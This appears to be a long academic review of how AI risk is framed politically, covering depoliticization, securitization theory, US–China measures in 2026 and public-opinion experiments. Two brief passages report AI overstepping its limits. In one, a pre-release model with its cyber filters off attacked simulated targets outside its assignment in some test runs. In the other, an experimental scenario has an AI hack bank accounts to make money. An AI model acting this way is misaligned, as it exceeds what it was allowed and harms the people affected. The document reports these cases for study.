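| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI wipes out or disempowers humanity unless governments intervene | Growth brings abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
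| Social order | AI labs don't take the danger seriously | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share control of research and receive pay for their part in it |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research and outruns human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and not building is sometimes right |
| Who can change the outcome | Governments, by creating a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements |

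According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, each imaginary narrows the range of policies that look reasonable. MIRI's leads towards central control by experts and reduces the options to halting development or dying. Andreessen's makes almost any regulation look like an attack on progress. Critical scholarship has informed European regulation, but Oldenburg and Papyshev think some of its writers describe injustice as so deeply built into AI that reform seems futile. They want governments to monitor the harms AI causes, try out policies on a small scale and revise them.

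Their most striking claim is that all three texts are deterministic, including DAIR's, although its staff reject the idea that AI is inevitable. They say this because DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless people organise against it, and MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments act. But a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless she takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and if conditional predictions like these count as determinism, so does nearly every warning.

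A narrower version of the claim is more defensible. A writer can insist that people have a choice and still depoliticize a matter discursively, by treating only one answer as rational. To apply this label, a coder has to show that the writer denies that reasonable people could prefer another policy. Recommending one policy isn't enough, because every party manifesto does that. Andreessen comes closest to meeting this test, since he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

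### Eighty-one peer-reviewed papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tested whether academic papers about existential risk from AI are more cautious than manifestos, which are meant to persuade. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper using a shared coding sheet.

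The researchers looked for assumptions that authors make without defending them. Many papers measure AI against humans and treat it as a rival. A considerable number define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that a machine will gain these qualities as its performance improves. Papers very often calculate when AI will escape control or how likely that is. Leonard Dung, a philosopher whose work is in the set, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

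Bareis and colleagues argue that the figures make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts" whose results seem to demand action. The figures may lend authors that authority, but giving a probability is not the same as claiming that something is inevitable. One author in the set puts the chance of human-level AI in the next few years at 5%, which means the author thinks it probably won't happen. Dung's conclusion, by contrast, does treat the future as settled.

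The most important finding for depoliticization is that almost none of the papers discuss the money, chips, data centres, ownership or politics on which AI depends. Most describe AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow. The omitted subjects are where a government could intervene, for example by taxing data centres or licensing the sale of chips, whereas a legislature can do nothing about growth that happens by itself. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in AI will run into physical and economic limits, and Leggett compares runaway AI to corporations that already manipulate people for profit.

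The researchers also say that policymakers should give these futures less priority, calling them "wishful worries". Their evidence doesn't support that advice, because even if the arguments in a set of papers are weak, the danger could still be real for reasons the papers don't give.

### Who says AI is inevitable

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues find that both enthusiasts and catastrophists describe a single, fixed future. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same in Andreessen's manifesto and in MIRI's. Bareis and colleagues report an almost "quasi-messianic" confidence that AI will surpass humans, even though the papers they studied mostly warn against it. Three teams using different texts agree that treating AI's future as settled isn't peculiar to people who sell AI or to people who fear it.

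In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts sentence by sentence, two each by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei. Ten of the texts combined promises of a near-utopian future with claims that technology drives progress. This is weaker evidence that the texts present progress as inevitable than it seems, because the second code covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. An executive who called technology the main cause of rising living standards would receive that code without having said that anything was inevitable.

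The studies disagree about whether critical writers share the deterministic view. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues say they do not, and one of their examples is a statement published by DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in DAIR's research philosophy. The two studies examined different DAIR documents, but their definitions probably explain more of the disagreement, since only Oldenburg and Papyshev count claims with "unless" as deterministic.

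Two studies also disagree about Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in autumn 2024 about the good that powerful AI could do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares it with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from the same autumn, and concludes that the two chief executives differ in rhetorical style but not structure. Pérez-Urbina rates Altman's essay as strongly devoted to technology and puts Amodei's in a milder class, partly because writers in that class contradict the idea that technology inevitably brings progress. The two studies therefore imply different answers to whether the companies' leaders leave room for choice.

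### Coding one claim

In November 2023 Elon Musk discussed AI on stage with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote Musk as predicting that "a time will come when there will be no jobs". A researcher coding the text can check whether this sentence fits each form of depoliticization.

- *Governmental.* Musk held no public office and Sunak gave up no power by talking to him, so the answer is no.
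- *Societal.* The coder would need to know whether people later argued less about work and came to see unemployment as a private misfortune. One sentence can't show that. It would take news coverage and parliamentary debates from before and after, and the event itself drew attention to the subject.
- *Discursive.* The sentence fits. Musk attaches no condition to the prediction and names nobody who removes the jobs, neither the employer who buys the software nor the legislature that decides how to tax it. Employment, which governments have treated as a matter of policy for generations, becomes something that will happen to people.

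The third answer is provisional, because the coder still has to check whether Musk or Sunak mentioned a choice nearby. The coding also depends on Musk's exact words. According to press reports of the event, he said that there will come a point where "no job is needed", and that people could still work for personal satisfaction. In that version he predicts what machines will be able to do but leaves open whether people will go on working, which makes the discursive code harder to defend.

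### What such samples can support

Studies of two, three, 14 or 31 chosen texts can show that a way of writing exists among influential people and explain how it works, but not how common it is. Pérez-Urbina had to leave out Musk and Demis Hassabis because neither had published a text of the required kind. Interviews and short posts, where much of the debate takes place, mostly didn't qualify. Bareis and colleagues' close reading covers the most texts, but they report their results mainly as "many", "some" or "almost no" papers, so rates can't be calculated. Their search terms also favoured people who already wrote about extinction, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere.

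The researchers also devised most of the categories in these studies themselves, and the results depend on which categories they use. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat Andreessen as the opposite of the existential-risk camp, whereas Bareis and colleagues say that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking. Andreessen's own writing fits the first description much better.

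Scoring texts numerically doesn't remove the problem. Pérez-Urbina gives the example of a 2,000-word text in which six sentences present technology as the driver of progress and four put efficiency first. The first kind has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, so the text scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 per thousand words. If both weights were 1, the same text would score 5. He publishes the weights and rightly calls the scores a guide to closer reading.

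Most of the texts are in English, and many come from the United States, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a 2022 study by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but drew different national lessons from it. They also describe Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses to the draft European AI law. Respondents disagreed with lawmakers, and often with one another, about matters such as how far law can steer technology, so the officials drafting the law had more than one possible future to consider.

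In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied a far larger corpus, made up of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They analyzed it with topic models, which group texts by similarities in their language, and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: whether designers program AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale computing, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up its development.

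People who argue about speed must think somebody can control it, which counts against the idea that the public debate allows only one future. But they may still all assume the same outcome. The interviewees also struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. This fits the argument about agency, though responsibility may be hard to assign whenever so many people build and use a system. Anthis and colleagues were mapping how people make sense of AI, not counting claims of inevitability, and a topic model could easily group "AI is inevitable" with "AI is not inevitable." To measure how common such claims are, at least two people would need to independently code a random sample from a corpus of this size.

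None of these studies measures what readers believed after reading the texts. Pérez-Urbina rules the question out of scope, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. Bareis and colleagues do report one case of the wording reaching a policymaker. In September 2023, less than four months after the Center for AI Safety published its May warning, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. But the Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, two years before the warning, so showing that the warning changed European policy would require comparing drafts from before and after May 2023.

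## AI as a security threat: securitization theory

In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and then proposed common rules and an international panel of experts, both ordinary political measures. Other leaders have cited mortal danger to claim powers they don't normally have, such as detaining people without trial. Political scientists call this *securitization*, in which a speaker presents something as an existential threat and an audience then accepts measures that normal politics would rule out.

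### The Copenhagen School

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, which gave the Copenhagen School its name. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they were responding to scholars who wanted to extend the idea of security from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan and Wæver feared that using the word would bring the state and its emergency powers into each new subject.

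They borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A bride who says "I do" is making a marriage, not describing one. Calling something a security matter can also change its status if the right person says it and others accept it. Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates the five parts of the process.

1. *The securitizing actor* makes the claim. This is usually somebody with authority, in this case Tony Blair.
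2. *The existential threat* is the danger the actor describes. Blair pointed to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.
3. *The referent object* is whatever the threat endangers, and it needs a recognised claim to survive. Here it was Britain and its allies.
4. *The audience* has to accept the claim. Blair addressed both MPs and the public.
5. *The emergency measure* is what acceptance makes possible, here a war against a country that had not attacked Britain.

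If the audience rejects the claim that something is a threat, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction, but politicians can securitize a real danger in the same way, so saying that they have securitized an issue doesn't mean that they invented the danger.

Buzan and his colleagues placed issues on a three-part scale. The state leaves a *non-politicized* issue alone, and few people debate it. A *politicized* issue is part of public policy, and governments decide on it and fund it under the usual rules. Governments handle a *securitized* issue outside those rules. They treat road deaths as ordinary policy, for example, but after September 2001 they cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars, even though traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do.

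The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Buzan and his colleagues required only that a claim find enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and researchers can't easily tell when that has happened. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, describes several attempts to identify when an audience has accepted a claim. Jackson looked for a change in policy, though policies can change a little or a lot. Roe separated moral support from a formal mandate. For example, Blair never won over the British public on the invasion of Iraq, but the House of Commons backed him by 412 votes to 149.

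Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, distinguishes swaying an audience's feelings from changing the rights and duties attached to an issue. Changes in rights and duties are easier to check, because public records can show who is now allowed or required to do something that the ordinary rules neither allowed nor required.

### Higher on the agenda, further from debate

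Depoliticization and securitization can both take a decision out of ordinary argument, but politicians behave in opposite ways when they use them. Gordon Brown gave up control of interest rates, and his colleagues could then decline to comment on them. A prime minister who declares a threat to national survival takes personal charge of it and talks about it constantly.

Securitized issues do not fit well on Hay's map. They are at the top, in the governmental sphere, where he would call them most political. But Hay also defines politics by the capacity to deliberate, which securitization has reduced. The map shows who handles an issue, but not how freely they can then debate it.

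The three questions describe this case better. The decision has moved, usually from a legislature or the courts to a small group around the head of government. The public still talks about the matter, perhaps more than before. The two theories overlap on the question of alternatives, because a speaker who says that survival is at stake often adds that there is no choice, which is discursive depoliticization.

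The Copenhagen School generally prefers *desecuritization*, the return of a matter from emergency treatment to normal bargaining. Its members and Burnham could therefore judge the same event differently. For example, British ministers created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after the panic over "mad cow disease". The Copenhagen School would see this as a welcome return to routine, while Burnham would see it as ministers distancing themselves from a dangerous subject.

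### Threats to everyone, and risks without an enemy

Most securitization concerns a state or a nation. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver explain that such groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who claims to protect all humanity struggles to find an audience. They use the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a larger scale, in which many smaller threats are organised under one global threat, as they were in the Cold War.

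No parliament can grant a mandate on behalf of all humanity, so macrosecuritization depends on the great powers. The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed their rivalry for the failure of earlier attempts. In 1946 the United States proposed placing atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later.

People can describe a danger without naming an enemy. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry argued that risk has a separate logic, which he called *riskification*. Talk of a threat describes a direct cause of harm, while talk of a risk describes the conditions that make harm possible. Corry disagreed with writers who thought governments were using the language of risk to make exceptional measures against hypothetical dangers permanent. The table adapts a later version of the distinction between threat and risk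 and adds invented examples about AI.

| Logic | What the speaker describes | What the speaker asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something that must survive | Defence, including secrecy and exceptional powers | "A rival state will soon use AI to disable our weapons" |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precaution, safety margins, resilience | "Companies in a race will test their models too little" |
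| Normal politics | A problem that people can adjust | A trade-off against other goods | "This hiring software is cheap but treats some applicants unfairly" |

Most talk of "structural risk" belongs in the second row, because people who use the term focus on incentives and rarely on enemies. Climate change is a useful precedent for the first row. Politicians often called it a security threat, and the UN Security Council debated it in 2007. But Oels (2012) found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures, so by the Copenhagen School's test the securitization of climate change had failed.

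### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these logics in 25 "speech acts" from the United States. The speech acts were official documents, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

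Government bodies differed sharply. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the codings and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each body's mandate explains much of this difference. They also consider whether the Trump administration preferred to speak of threats and the Biden administration of risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 reads more like the texts that speak of risks.

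The scientists mostly spoke on behalf of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based macrosecuritization, because the signatories warn of catastrophe but ask for research and international governance. They class the 22-word statement of May 2023 as threat-based. This classification is doubtful, because the signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority and named no emergency measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and an investor in AI, was an exception among the experts. His 2024 essay cast the United States as the defender of the "free world" against China.

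Counting the words in a policy text can also mislead about the legal powers behind it. Biden's order was full of the language of risk, but its duty to report on the training and testing of large models rested on a security power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such a duty is normal in industries such as aviation and medicines, but Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents authority over industry for national defence. Congress held no vote on the duty, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

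The study covers what speakers said, not whether anyone accepted it. The researchers' employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded the study, so their preference for treating AI as a risk to manage is not surprising, though they argue for it openly.

### One word in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both, the score is

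ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y).

A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 out of 1,000 windows, "health" in 50, and both in 40. By chance, both would appear in only 5, so the score is about 0.65.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
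| Terms best linked to other well-linked terms | Conformity assessment, approved inspection bodies | Education, employment | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The Europeans certify a product, the Americans tune an engineering system sector by sector, and the Chinese keep a social infrastructure stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it explains why governments that agree on words fail to coordinate.

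The American result is weaker than it looks. The windows overlap, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 of them. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows, which is what a single use of each word would produce. By comparison, "health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts. The finding that American officials think of safety as technical performance may therefore depend on one sentence. In the Chinese texts, "rights and interests" scores 0.225, almost as high as "stability", so the emphasis on order is also a matter of interpretation.

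Guo and Zhang assume that governments have securitized AI and study what came afterwards. But they found certification, rules for schools and employers, and registration with regulators, which are all routine administration. These measures show governments politicizing AI, and perhaps riskifying it, without the exceptional stage that the Copenhagen School describes. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do.

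### Three measures of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American officials were describing AI in terms of survival and rivalry more than at any time in the period these studies cover. But a securitizing move succeeds only if an audience accepts an exceptional measure, and none of the year's three most prominent measures clearly meets that test.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The precaution had some basis, because in trials of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's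 *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI did not need an audience's acceptance, because a company may decline to sell a product. Its decision gave no official new powers and took no legal right from any citizen. The company used the language of precaution, having said in August only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The decision about who may use a powerful hacking tool stayed in what Hay calls the private sphere, although one might expect a government to make it.

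**The US-China dialogue.** On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system at the White House later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would go forward at a summit in Shenzhen the following week, and that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted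 that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

This is the nearest thing to macrosecuritization in 2026. Each government was the other's audience, and each accepted that some AI incidents endanger both. But the warning channel they agreed on is ordinary diplomacy, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and neither government gave up a power or took a new one. The channel is also a modest test of Guo and Zhang's pessimism, because the two governments can use it without sharing an idea of safety. They do need a common list of what counts as an incident, and they had not published one.

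The chip controls that the negotiators left out fit the Copenhagen School's description better. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department make export rules without the public consultation required of most American agencies, and largely without the court review they face. Congress was the audience, and it had given its approval in advance. But in August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Officials would be unlikely to have made that deal if they believed those chips threatened the country's survival.

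On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name follows a 29 September order for federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The change of name creates no new power, just as renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute created none. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members.

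Clayton uses the language of threat. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and mentioned the country's adversaries, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He wants to protect America's lead, and the danger is that someone else might take it. The Force's powers are much more limited than this language suggests. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it will also deal with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, which governments don't usually do in an emergency.

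A president can set up a task force alone, so the Force needed no approval. Khaleej Times describes lawmakers under pressure from voters to curb AI or slow it down. Trump argued against this, saying a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. Leaders usually claim an emergency to justify more state action, but this claim supported less. If Congress accepted it, AI companies would escape ordinary legislation, which could affect democratic choice as much as a new emergency power would.

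### Does the security frame help?

One argument for treating AI as a security matter is speed. Governments already have ministries, money and laws for national security, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think starting there is easier than starting with a treaty. They cite biological weapons, which states gave up for their own security before they negotiated a convention against them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the convention followed in 1972. However, the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, so the precedent is less reassuring than they suggest.

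They also argue that a measure aimed at a rival can protect everybody. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for criminals to steal. Some scholars of climate change likewise want politicians to declare an emergency, because normal politics has moved too slowly. Normal politics could also be too slow for AI if its most dangerous abilities arrive within a few years.

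Wæver objects that states may use security claims to expand their power without good reason. With AI, rivalry between states may be the larger worry. Governments that see AI as a means of victory will tend to spend more on it, test it less and distrust agreements. In an extreme case, one government might attack another's data centres to stop it from building a decisive system first. This is the security dilemma, in which one state arms in self-defence, its neighbours, unsure of its intentions, arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe.

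Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, objects on democratic grounds, arguing that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "cold war" serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate. Export controls are the most persuasive example. If people think of them as a safety measure, they may not notice that worsening relations with China could increase the danger as much as reduce it. Wang also cites a November 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures doesn't face an existential threat of her own. Swyngedouw's objection to treating humanity as a single victim applies here too.

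The wider claim that such language closes debate doesn't fit Wang's other example. California's SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent mass-casualty disasters caused by very large models, divided scientists, companies and Democratic politicians. It passed the legislature in the normal way, and the governor vetoed it 17 days after Wang's article appeared.

Riskification can also spread a vague and lasting sense of insecurity, and people may come to police their own behaviour. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept these drawbacks but still prefer riskification to the language of threats, as a step towards handling AI through normal politics.

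The effect of calling AI a security threat depends largely on whether the speaker means that the technology is dangerous or that a rival country is. A model that escapes its developers' control or helps a terrorist make a virus endangers both the United States and China, so either government can treat it as a national security matter and still want the other to succeed in preventing it. Fear of falling behind gives a government no reason to want its rival to succeed. American policy in late 2026 reflected both concerns. Bessent was negotiating a warning channel with China while serving on the Force meant to keep the United States ahead of it.

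## Surveys and experiments on how risk messages affect the public

Critics of extinction warnings often assume that the public has a limited supply of worry. They expect that the more people hear about machines escaping human control, the less they will care about jobs, bias and the power of AI companies, until those subjects drop out of public debate. This would be societal depoliticization, and it would be easier to detect than the post-political condition, which theorists attribute to whole societies, because if the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms than people who haven't.

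### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that prediction on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

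In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

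| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

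The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, without making them less inclined to think it could cause present harms. In the first study, the headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too. Participants in the third study rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The −0.42 effect is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third study did not replicate it. That study's p-value of 0.45 implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely. The two studies also differed in design, though, because half of the later study's sample was British and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The phrase "do not distract" is therefore a little stronger than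 the data support. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi discuss ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as present harms. They don't include the power of AI companies, which is central to O'Sullivan's complaint about superintelligence talk, so that part of the complaint is still untested.

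### Five headlines and three years of news

Critics who talk about distraction usually mean something slower than a change of mind after five headlines. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and found that the answers closely matched the emphasis the news media gave each issue. Political scientists call this effect agenda-setting, and it works through repetition and through what editors leave out. In the Zurich experiments, articles about extinction did not displace articles about issues such as warehouse work. Participants could also rate themselves very worried about every risk, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings.

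The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gets the scope of the Zurich result about right. It treats the result as evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, and leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Evidence on those effects has to come from budgets and government records, as it did in O'Sullivan's argument about Biden's executive order.

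The claim that talk of existential risk distracts governments and companies from present harms also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps, one of which is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, there would still need to be evidence that the money made governments or companies neglect present harms.

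### From worry to demands for action

Whether people want somebody to act matters more for depoliticization than how concerned they are. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene.

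Of those who read no statement, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Similarly, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in a study of 2,142 Americans that reading good news about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating it. These results suggest that optimistic messages are more likely than warnings to reduce demand for political control.

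Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of petitions on the website Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. The researchers' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization overstates their result, because the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points each, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. The effect of a single extinction headline would probably fade as quickly, although people who follow the news see new ones all the time.

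Warnings about extinction may also do little to get people to act, whatever their effect on concern about other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilize the public, which gives them a reason to get the answer right but also an interest in promoting their own approach.

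### Whom people blame

Describing AI risk as structural may leave readers just as worried but unable to see anyone to hold responsible. Most of the relevant experiments compare wording that presents the AI as an actor with wording that presents it as a tool.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. In one version, recommendation systems "make predictions" about what people want to buy, while in the other, companies use the systems to make predictions. Participants then read about cases of harm and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The wording made little or no difference to where they ranked the developer.

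Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which included a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they ranked developers and users much as before. For developers, the Bayes factor was 3.27 in favour of no change, meaning that the results were about three times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence at best. The harm scenarios also differed before and after the reading, which could have hidden a small shift.

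*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a fragile effect of wording on how much responsibility people assign to a company for harm caused by its AI. In the experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose bad medical advice killed one patient. Some read that the program "made an error", while others read a version that put more emphasis on the company that built it. The statistical model suggests that the first wording shifted responsibility away from the company, but the plain averages don't show this. Students who read that wording gave the company 72 points out of 100, and the others gave it 69.

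Results also depend on whom participants can blame and how they are asked to assign blame. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45, but the developer was not an option. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Joo found that people who saw an AI as humanlike blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

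### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that attributes the same AI harm to a company, a government or impersonal forces and then measures blame and support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close, but it varies who writes the rules rather than who caused the harm. *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, an earlier American study, offers a better model. Participants were told that a worker had lost a job to a machine, a foreign worker or a domestic worker, then asked whether the worker was at fault and deserved benefits.

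An experiment on "structural risk" could use an invented hospital program that misses signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after its maker releases it early. Everyone would read the same facts, followed by one of these explanations or by none:

- The company cut its testing short to beat a rival.
- The government had decided not to require tests before release.
- Competitive pressure across the industry led to shorter testing.
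- Competitive pressure across the industry led to shorter testing, and the legislature could require every company to test for longer.

Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the parties and also rate each party separately, because Joo's results suggest that the two methods can give different answers. They would say whether anyone could have prevented the deaths and whether they supported a law on testing, and they could send a real message to their representative. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measures people's sense of control when officials use AI, and this study could include similar questions.

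If Rohin Shah is right that "structural" suggests nobody was in the wrong, the third explanation should make readers blame the company less. Less blame alone would not be depoliticization. David Krueger's defence of the word holds if those readers support an industry-wide law at least as strongly as readers of the first explanation do. It fails if they blame the company less, support the law less and call the deaths unavoidable. Comparing the third and fourth explanations would show whether naming a body that can act reverses these effects. Detecting a five-point difference in support for the law, from a baseline near 50%, takes about 1,570 people per group, or about 7,850 for all five. The researchers should also survey participants again after two months, when most of the effect may have gone.

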